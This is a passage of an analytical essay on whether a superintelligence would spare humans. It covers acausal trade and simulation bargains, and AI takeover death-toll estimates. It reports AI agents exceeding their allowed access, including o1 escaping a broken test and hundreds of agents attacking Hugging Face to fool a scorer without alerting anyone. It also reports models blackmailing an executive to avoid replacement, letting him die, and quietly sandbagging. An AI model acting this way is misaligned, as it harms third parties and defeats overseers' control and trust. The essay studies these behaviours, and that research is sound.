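One reader pointed out that victorious AIs could also run simulations, and reward the AIs that ignored people. Matolcsi replied that the victorious AIs would also have to offer larger rewards than humans did. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to try, because it would be giving planets to other paperclip maximisers, which would make only the paperclips it could have made itself.

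### Trading with worlds that nobody can reach

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose Anna and Ben have each found the other's lost dog. They can't contact each other, but each knows the other's character well. If Anna feeds Ben's dog only because she predicts that Ben will feed hers, and Ben reasons the same way, both dogs get fed without any agreement.

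According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches that can no longer affect one another. In some branches, people may give their superintelligence the goals they intended, while in others the AI takes over. People who survive in the first kind of branch could give some of their planets to the kind of AI that would have spared its makers in the second. A paperclip maximiser that cared about paperclips in every branch would lose a few by sparing humans where it took over and gain more in the branches where people kept control.

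Matolcsi thinks this is basically the same bargain as his test, and a little algebra shows why. Let q be the share of branches in which a civilisation survives, and B the share of its resources that it sets aside for rewards. If it runs N simulations, each AI that passes gets B/N. For every real takeover, which happens in a share 1 − q of branches, there are qN/(1 − q) simulated ones. Multiplying the number of simulations by the reward for each makes N cancel out, and the AI does better by sparing people if:

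q × B > (1 − q) × C

A civilisation therefore can't improve its offer to such an AI by running more simulations, because it would have to divide the same reward among more AIs. Soares made this point in the comments, saying that neither the simulations nor their number mattered to the argument. Matolcsi's title is a little misleading for the same reason. As he says himself, nobody is tricking the AI, because people in luckier worlds are rewarding it for sparing people in unluckier ones.

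The number of simulations could still matter for an AI with other goals. If an AI wanted only to keep existing, a civilisation could offer that to a million copies almost as easily as to one. Matolcsi hoped to demand much more from such an AI, perhaps even that it hand over power to a successor with human goals. He later agreed that this probably wouldn't work, because others could make the AI similar offers.

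### Whether enough civilisations would survive to pay

The last formula depends heavily on the number of surviving civilisations. The table shows the smallest share of its resources that each one would have to give up, for two estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people.

| Branches that survive | AI loses 1 part in 100 million | AI loses 1 part in 60 billion (a month's delay) |
|---|---|---|
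| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 100 million | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 11 million | 1 part in 6.7 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 100,000 | 1 part in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Ten times everything it has | 1.7% |

The survivors could easily supply enough matter for the bargain if one branch in ten survives, and it is still possible at one in a million. Soares thinks the true fraction could be far lower. If only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², survived, all the survivors' matter would barely be enough to secure a single star for the branches that failed.

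A person can think that humanity has a 50% chance and still accept a figure like this. Suppose an envelope holds a thousand tickets, either all winners or all losers, and you don't know which. Your chance of drawing a winner is 50%, but if you draw a loser, all the other tickets are losers too. Similarly, if building a safe superintelligence is too hard for a civilisation like ours, nearly all the branches close to ours will fail along with us.

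Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that history is more sensitive to chance than this. For instance, quantum events can change who is born. If Soares thinks his own life's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, and chance decided decades ago whether he would exist, then the share of branches since then that survive must be far higher than one in 2⁷⁵. This is a good reply to Soares's figure, but it doesn't show that the survivors would have enough resources to make up for the delay. If only one branch in ten billion survived, each survivor would have to give up a sixth of its resources to make up for a one-month delay, and it couldn't make up for a delay of more than about six months.

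The survivors could also come from branches that split from ours earlier, such as 50 years ago. Soares agreed that there would be more of them, but they would have many more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about ours. Alien civilisations could also all adopt a policy of rescuing one another before they knew which of them would succeed, as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. Soares thinks the successful ones would have to give up a lot because failures would tend to happen together, just as an insurer does badly if every house it covers is on the same street.

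Soares also argued at first that survivors couldn't work out which civilisations had really died, and would waste most of their payments on ones that had never existed. Matolcsi offered him a bet, and while they were settling the terms, Matolcsi persuaded him that this was wrong. Survivors could, for example, watch the aliens in their own region until one species was about to build a dangerous AI. Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of such a bargain was not vanishingly small. He still thought it clearer to picture aliens buying us, and expected many of them to do so on a whim.

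### Whether the survivors would want to pay

A civilisation able to save people in other branches might prefer to spend its resources at home. Matolcsi accepts that a strict utilitarian would refuse to give up ten planets of happy people to save one. He relies on people who remember fearing that an AI would kill their families, and he wouldn't need many of them. If eight billion people shared the universe equally, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, which would cover the whole payment if humanity survives in half of all branches. If it survives in only one in ten, the payment would take 720 people.

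Some readers doubted that anyone could guarantee keeping such a promise. One compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures, which for a millionaire is one cent. But he softened his promise after several people warned that binding commitments might expose us to blackmail. He now says he will pay unless a serious new objection comes up.

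Soares suggests that survivors could instead recreate the dead in their own simulations, which might be easier than paying a distant AI to spare people. This might satisfy someone who mainly wanted those people to have good lives, but not someone who wanted to stop the killing, since the people on the doomed Earth would still die.

Other buyers could raise the price of our survival, even if they didn't want the Earth. Suppose an AI somewhere offered our paperclip maximiser two planets' worth of paperclips for every planet it filled with staples. Leaving us one planet would then lose it two planets' worth of paperclips rather than one. Soares thinks there would be many such offers. Matolcsi thinks humans would usually win anyway, because he expects few of the other bidders to care about the Earth as much as some humans do. If the price were two planets and humans offered ten, they would still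 win, but nobody knows what the price would be.

The reader who estimated a 5–10% chance of help from aliens estimated only a 1% chance of help from human survivors in other branches, mainly because he expected so few survivors.

### Whether an AI would reason this way

A machine could be clever enough to take over the world and still ignore offers from people it will never meet. Matolcsi imagines it refusing to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen, and acknowledges that many shrewd people would also refuse.

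If an AI judges actions only by what they cause, acausal trade gives it no reason to spare us, because nothing it does here can affect another branch. The possibility that it is being tested in a simulation could still give it a reason, because sparing the simulated people would cause it to receive the reward. This is Matolcsi's main reason for wanting to run simulations rather than just predict what AIs would do.

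*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes the argument that an AI is likely to adopt acausal reasoning because agents who trade acausally can all end up better off. An acausal theory can be best by its own standard without helping the agents who follow it acquire more resources, so competition need not favour them. Training might not favour them either, since developers mostly reward an AI for results that its actions cause.

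Soares stresses that even an AI that reasoned acausally would cooperate only if the other side's payment depended on what it did. If survivors were going to pay regardless, it would take the planets and still kill us. The survivors would therefore have to predict its behaviour accurately, which a superintelligence might do by simulating it. People today can't, which is why Soares dismisses the idea of releasing an AI in return for a promise of half the universe. We couldn't tell an AI that would keep the promise from one that wouldn't, so the AI would lose nothing by breaking it.

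Like an AI's slight concern for humans, a reward of any plausible size would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself. Suppose an AI could raise its chance of winning from 99% to 99.1% by killing most people. On average, it would gain a thousandth of the reachable universe, which is 10,000 times a reward of one ten-millionth of it. Matolcsi accepts this, and also thinks that some AIs might want things no decent civilisation would give them, so it might be impossible to make a deal with them.

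### Letters to future AIs

Some people have made these appeals to the AI directly. In 2023, James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published an open letter to a future AI, giving it reasons to spare humanity even if it didn't care about us. Chakrabarti (2025) expanded the letter, hoping it would end up in AI training data. He admits that the attempt is probably "quixotic".

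The letter makes all three arguments: the AI may be in a simulation that tests its intentions, it may one day meet aliens who judge it by how it treated us, and humans in other branches may do what it wants if it keeps us alive. Chakrabarti adds that the AI may eventually build other AIs that it can't fully control, particularly if they are light years away. Sparing its own makers may help establish a norm that protects it from those AIs.

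The argument about aliens is weaker than it looks. A superintelligence deciding whether to trust another would probably want to know how the other had treated its equals, rather than how it had treated weaker beings. People who eat meat still keep their contracts with one another, and their business partners seldom consider their diet when deciding whether to trust them.

Critics of the 2023 letter compared its warnings about traps and simulations to religion, because they require the AI to obey an unseen judge and can never be disproved. An AI that refused to act until it was certain that nobody was testing it would have to obey forever, and it might notice that the letter was written to produce this result. One critic also argued that most of the benefits described in the letter would require only a few thousand people, whom an AI could keep in a space station. This is a fair objection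 to the arguments about curiosity and future trade, but it doesn't apply to a test that rewards the AI only if it leaves everyone alone.

Matolcsi hopes that an AI will take his post as evidence that civilisations like ours keep their side of the bargain. The post is some evidence that people have thought of the bargain and that at least one of them means it. But he gave up almost nothing to write it, and people in a civilisation that later decided to keep its planets could have written the same thing.

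## What present AI systems show about resources and human interests

Researchers can't observe how a superintelligence would treat people, but they can test two of the disputed assumptions on existing AI systems. One is that a trained system will seek resources or access that its task doesn't allow. The other is that it will give little or no weight to people who are in its way (a w at or near zero in the earlier formula).

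There is now good evidence that AI systems seek extra access, at least when stuck on a hard task. The evidence on their concern for people is mixed, and most tests are too crude to distinguish slight concern from none.

### Whether training makes models seek power

InstrumentalEval uses 76 written tasks to test whether a language model's answers contain the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The tasks cover avoiding shutdown, breaking into computers, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share the developers' aims, and deceiving people. No category is specifically about gathering resources, so the benchmark tests instrumental convergence in general better than it tests the part most relevant to whether a superintelligence would use humans as raw material.

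Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate worked examples and then to favour better answers over worse ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it earned rewards for answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems. If rewards teach a model to seek power, the effect should appear at this stage.

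GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and Alparslan and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as instrumental.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning to favour better answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

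The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first row and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for narrow, checkable tasks may focus a model on the reasoning that solves them without creating a general pressure to seek power.

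The early rise is less certain than the later fall. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of those at step 200, little better than a coin toss. The fall may simply reflect a limit on answer length. Alparslan and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, so if the model learned to reason at greater length, some of its later answers may have ended before it reached a plan.

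InstrumentalEval also measures only what a model writes. A model can describe how to avoid shutdown without having that as a goal. It can also leave such plans out of its answers and still take whatever access it finds during real tasks.

### The test that failed to start

Yudkowsky's example of a model doing this comes from OpenAI's safety tests of o1 in 2024. OpenAI had challenged the model to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. A bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network and found that a second mistake had given it access to the system running the test. It used that access to start the program in a way that revealed the flag.

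In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky traces this behaviour to o1's training, in which OpenAI rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. This taught the model to notice errors, back up and look for another approach. He argues that this persistence comes with the ability OpenAI was trying to sell, because no equally simple version of o1 would work this way on difficult questions but give up when a test is broken.

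The episode is good evidence that a trained model will use access its makers didn't mean to give it. It is weaker evidence that models collect resources for their own sake, since o1 took only what it needed to get the flag. It was also a single attempt, by a version of the model that hadn't finished its safety training. But an indifferent superintelligence would have reason to collect resources if more of them always helped with its task, even if it didn't value them for their own sake.

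### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, after hundreds of AI agents got stuck at the same time. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. One of the three investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of what it would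 take to spare humanity appear in earlier sections.

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face incident during its busiest hour. It found that most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though many had several motives. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to steal the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats that account.

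| What the agent hoped to get | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Whatever it happened to find | 44 |
| A benefit for other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

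The agents had no need to fool the scorer. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), they had discovered how to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

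This closely resembles Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips and which keeps using resources to check that it has them. Each agent had a small, finite goal and already had what it needed to achieve it. Hundreds of them still entered another company's servers just because they were uncertain whether the result would count.

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials come closest here to the general resource-seeking that Bostrom predicts. Agents took control of computing space that an outside customer was renting, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. The agent that became a main coordinator of the attack had no clear idea how the attack would help. It reasoned that private records might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

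Bostrom also expects agents to try to continue existing, but some of these agents agreed to end their own runs, or risk crashing them, to gain information for the rest. Many thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose. Others still protected their own chances. One cancelled an experiment when it estimated that the risk to its task was above 10% and the chance of any benefit below 5%. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some settings. Giving up one run to help hundreds can make sense for near-identical copies with similar tasks, so theories about a single agent's survival may poorly predict how copies behave.

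An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out about 95% of the attack, and METR couldn't run its own tests on that model. Most of the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off for the test. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it didn't have time to check the motives in detail. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but 97 out of 100 is high enough that the overall finding would probably hold even with many errors.

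The incident was extreme, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of others of its kind across all the major AI companies. Seeking access beyond the assigned task no longer appears confined to thought experiments. In the published accounts, the agents were trying to complete a task or get a good score. The accounts don't show agents gathering power for purposes of their own.

### How the agents treated the people they attacked

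The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR found that these doubts very rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

There were exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another found it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using its stolen access. A third asked the other agents to consent to its emailing a researcher for a private dataset. One of them vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped it.

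Except for the one that refused, these agents gave up small advantages and kept large ones. An agent with a small but positive w would do the same, but so would one that had learned a list of forbidden acts on which manipulating strangers was more firmly forbidden than breaking into servers. The agent that vetoed the email considered whether the contact would be unwanted, which at least concerns the researcher's wishes, but it also considered whether sending the email would break the rules of the task.

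Telling a human would have been the simplest way to protect Hugging Face. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report the problem and didn't look for one.

The attack is also relevant to the hope that several AIs could keep one another in check, which works only if they don't all fail together. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files. The agent that refused to take part did not change the outcome.

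### Putting a price on a life

Researchers can work out what models value before an incident occurs by asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had them answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first.

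They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ², and the chance that the AI prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the AI should choose x about 84% of the time. This kind of model fitted the choices of larger AIs better than those of smaller ones. The largest AIs were also more consistent. They preferred x to y and y to z, but z to x, in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.

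To compare human lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each nationality:

value = a ln N + b

The exchange rate between two nationalities is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal values. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If this is really how the model weighs people, its w is above zero but varies with who they are, and the model also gives weight to its own interests.

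The logarithm makes the exchange rates look more dramatic than the underlying choices. If two nationalities have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the power of (the gap between their b values divided by a). A gap of 2.3 gives a rate of about 10 if a is 1, but about 100 if a is 0.5. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives has a small a, so even a mild preference for one country can produce an extreme ratio.

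Other results in *Utility Engineering* are more encouraging for humans. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, regardless of size. But larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, as Bostrom would expect. That makes slightly wrong values harder to correct.

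### Whether the exchange rates mean anything

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to rate two lives equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares a four-point scale, which forces GPT-4o to favour one group, with a five-point scale that includes a neutral option. The four-point scale produced a ranking of nationalities much like the one that Mazeika and colleagues found, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o consistently rated lives equally.

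*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that between 48% and 100% of the stated preferences of 24 language models were neutral when the choices included "equal preference" and "depends". A forced choice can still reveal a preference that a model doesn't state, if the model consistently picks the same option. But it can also make a very slight leaning, or a habit of wording, look like a firm preference. Mazeika has since said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one.

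The rates also depend on the task the model is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same kinds of choice while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the broad order of the models' values stayed much the same, but the exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into 25 to one or four to one. They note that a recent Anthropic system card, a developer's report on a model's behaviour and risks, also found that preferences changed with who asked and how.

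Whether an AI has any real concern for people matters more to humanity's fate than the exact rate at which it values one person against another. An AI that valued an American one-tenth as much as a Japanese person would be grossly unfair, but it might still spare both if doing so used a billionth of its resources. A bigger worry would be an AI whose concern for people changed with the task, so that it might protect them when writing an essay but disregard them when running a power station.

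### Preferences that don't make models try harder

If models want the outcomes they choose, they should work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They used Mazeika's method to find out what each model preferred. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund either something it had ranked highly, such as saving many lives in a country it favoured, or something it had ranked low.

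The prize made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work. A panel of AI judges, who didn't know which prize was at stake, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. The models were able to do better work when prompted differently. When they were urged to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, and even when they were told that they were "world-class" rather than "skilled", it won 61.2%.

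Harmful causes did affect the models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the result to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time, and only 29.9% of the time for grant abstracts. Zhou and Ackerman had already removed outright refusals, so the models seem to have quietly done a worse job. This is some of the clearest evidence that models will do a task less well for the sake of human interests.

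The contrast resembles Carlsmith's distinction between promoting welfare and respecting boundaries. These models didn't try harder to save lives, but they held back from helping to cause harm. Holding back is more useful for human survival, since a superintelligence would only have to refrain from destroying us. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes partly because developers were likely to have trained models to avoid them. The models may have learned to avoid familiar kinds of harm rather than harm in general, and nobody has trained them to refuse a request to heat the oceans by running too many computers.

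### The man in the server room

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether 16 models from several developers would protect a person when given control of the email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

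In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. An automatic alert would bring help unless the model cancelled it. Most of the models would cancel it, leaving him to die. In the blackmail scenario, telling models not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was very contrived. They had left the model few other ways to achieve its goal, and the crucial facts arrived together in a handful of emails. A model might reasonably have taken this for a story in which the AI was supposed to be the villain. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have made it behave better, which counts against the story explanation.

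Later models did much better in tests of this kind, but it is hard to know how much they had changed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, rarely behaved this way but often remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic's scenarios have also been public since June 2025, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of them.

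The Hugging Face attack avoids part of this problem. The agents knew they were being tested, since they spent days trying to fool the scorer, but they also knew Hugging Face was real and outside the test. Knowing about the test didn't make them behave well, because they thought of it as an automatic scorer to get past rather than a judgment of their character by people. METR found that they often reasoned about evading automated checks and only rarely about deceiving humans.

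### Telling slight concern from none

The trapped executive scenario tests for strong concern, because saving him meant the model would be replaced and lose its assigned goal. The case for slight concern is about an AI that would give up perhaps a sixty-billionth of its resources to keep the Earth liveable. A model could care that much about people and still fail every test in which protecting them would noticeably reduce its chance of success. If saving someone lowers the model's expected score by 1%, any concern too weak to justify that loss will look the same as indifference, even if it is ten million times stronger than humanity would need.

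Cases in which an AI system gives up almost nothing by sparing people are more relevant, and systems have behaved better in them. The agents that declined to email a stranger or delete a company's machines gave up very little by declining. But we should expect the same behavior from a system that has only learned to look kind, since developers reward looking kind. Not telling anyone about the attack is harder to classify, because a warning would have taken an agent very little effort but might have ended the cheating it was relying on.

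Good behaviour in tests does little to rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Among 1,200 agents, that rate would mean three or four failures, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

No present system has had the chance to take over the world safely either, so an AI's good behaviour proves as little as Yudkowsky's contented people do. Bad behaviour may be equally misleading, because the agents in July were stuck on impossible tasks, and a superintelligence with the whole solar system's resources might rarely be in that position.

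Some results would still affect the argument. If agents regularly stopped after completing a task and gave back the access they had gained, even when more access would have made success more certain, that would support the view that AIs needn't want everything. The July agents did the opposite. Christiano's case would be stronger if models protected people in ways nobody had trained them to, gave up more when more people were at risk, and changed course when those people objected. Soares's worry that an AI might care about something close to humans would gain support if models protected whatever fitted a description of human welfare while overriding what the people they dealt with said they wanted.

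The most informative experiment would let a model protect people using almost no resources, and would vary only how likely the model thought it was that anyone would ever check what it did. If it still protected people when it was convinced that nobody would check, the natural explanation would be that it cared about them slightly. If it stopped, its earlier kindness was probably a way of satisfying its overseers, and a superintelligence wouldn't have overseers to satisfy.

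## Estimates of how many people a takeover would kill

Tests of present AI systems can't yet show whether a superintelligence would care slightly about people, and there are no past takeovers to learn from, so estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill are guesses. Several people in this dispute have given theirs as percentages. Christiano says readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure. He might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

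The numbers still help show where two people disagree, as long as both are answering the same question. A conditional estimate is how many people would die if a takeover happened. An unconditional estimate also accounts for the chance that no takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, and a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the conditional chance of extinction is 50% and the unconditional chance is 10%.

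### How Greenblatt reaches his figures

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average. He defines extinction as a takeover leaving no humans alive within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will or rewires them into someone very different without their informed consent.

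He begins with industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because someone else will pay them to. At first he supposes that this motive would fail to save people about 20% of the time, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. He then lowers this to 15%, because he sees a 30% chance that the AIs would want people to live strongly enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. The chance that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough is therefore:

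0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

This leaves a 28% chance of disaster, which Greenblatt reduces to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand their industry quickly. He divides the 25% into a 15% chance that industry kills everyone and a 10% chance that it kills a large share of people.

He then adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. If industry doesn't kill everyone, he sees a further 5% chance that the AIs would do so in order to gain or keep power. Humanity has to survive all three dangers:

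0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

The chance of extinction is therefore about 22%, or 24% if we add the three figures. Greenblatt rounds it to 25%, which is reasonable for guesses this rough.

In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. He doesn't show how he gets this figure, but his other guesses roughly produce it. In those cases, industry would kill about 16% of people on average and the struggle for power about 21%. Allowing for overlap, and adding a little for AIs that want to harm people, gives about 36%. His expected death toll is then:

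0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

An expected toll of about 50% is an average over possible outcomes, so the death of about half of humanity may itself be unlikely. For example, the expected toll would be 50% if an AI were equally likely to kill everyone or no one.

### Changing one guess

Greenblatt's result depends mostly on his estimate of an 85% chance that the AIs have some motive to keep people alive. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's copy of the notes shared many of his intuitions but put this chance at no more than 10–15%.

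How much difference this makes depends on what would happen if the AIs had no such motive. Greenblatt says everyone would die if the AIs also had effectively all power. He gives a 15% chance that the motive is missing and a 15% chance of extinction through industry, so in the table we assume that the two stay equal and leave his other guesses unchanged.

| Chance of some motive to spare people | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
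|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |

The reader's figure makes extinction very likely instead of unlikely. Someone who put the chance of any motive to spare humans at 1% would get a 99% chance of extinction from the same calculation. This one guess could therefore explain much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and those who expect everyone to die.

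Another reader objected to the guess that a small motive would fail only 20% of the time. This reader thought failure should be the default, because the AI might spend every spare galaxy on something it liked better. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that the AI cares enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. With that definition, the objection is a reason to lower the 85% rather than raise the 20%, but either change makes extinction more likely.

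Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In a comment on Redwood Research's notes, he estimated a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at 75%, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original figure. The chance would be lower if the two tend to go together, as he expects, or if the conditions fail.

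He also raised the chance that industry would kill most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% refers to industry alone, the total chance of extinction becomes about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. For example, if an AI scanned everyone's brain without asking, the number of deaths might be zero or eight billion, depending on the definition used.

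### Deaths that don't require indifference

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might kill many of them in a war with another AI. As an earlier section showed, stopping to protect people would let its rivals get far ahead. The AIs could all agree to stop, but a participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* noted that they might divide everything between themselves and forget to include humanity. European governments similarly met in Berlin in 1884 to agree on rules for claiming African territory without any African rulers present.

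A weaker AI might kill people because it could still lose to them. One reader of Redwood Research's notes thought this was by far the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so it might release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without human workers. Another reader feared that such an AI would start a nuclear war by breaking into military computers or faking orders. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

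Greenblatt also takes some comfort from coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Readers answered that coup leaders want people to rule and may need foreign customers, while an AI might need neither. This is a serious weakness in the comparison. Greenblatt's better argument is that mass killing would provoke a response, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to wait. By the time it was strong enough to kill everyone safely, it might gain very little from it. Killing 90% of people also might not help it much more than killing 30%.

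Waiting is less likely to protect people if there are many AIs. Suppose 20 AIs are trying to gain power, and each has an independent 5% chance of being in a position where a pandemic would help it. There is a 64% chance that at least one is in that position. The pandemic could kill billions even if the AI that started it then failed to take over. Greenblatt notes that some precautions could therefore save many lives even if they didn't stop an AI from eventually taking over.

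Impatience could also lead an AI to kill. Greenblatt thinks an impatient AI would be more willing to accept a deal, but a comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll from December 2025, suggests that it could also be more violent. Developers usually replace their models fairly soon, and a model that expected this would gain nothing by waiting. It might therefore attempt a takeover with only a small chance of success, using violence or the threat of it. A model that had escaped could take its time and might not need to hurt anyone.

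An AI might have goals that concern people or the Earth specifically. Christiano suggests that it might want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre even if other planets were available, or might simply dislike humans. Greenblatt points out that humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up wanting something specific from them, such as everyone's approval, and might rewire their brains to get it. An AI could also, he says, harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. He gives only an 8% chance that such motives would kill many people, partly because he expects an AI that thought carefully about its goals to prefer something less tied to the humans who happen to be alive.

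Levin, whose reply to Greenblatt appeared earlier, thinks a rogue AI might be irrational. In his view, AIs that defy people today are usually hallucinating, or have slipped into a deranged or malicious persona, so a superintelligence might kill everyone even at great risk to itself. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this description very well. Most of the agents pursued a clear aim and explained their reasons, though they were wrong about how the test worked. An AI could similarly misjudge how dangerous people were, and kill them for no good reason without being deranged.

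### How the other estimates compare

Christiano's estimate is close to Greenblatt's. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50% rather than 99%. In 2023 he also gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that would kill most people, which implies about 50% if a takeover happens. His total of 20% for most people dying also includes a 9% chance that they would die for other reasons within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI.

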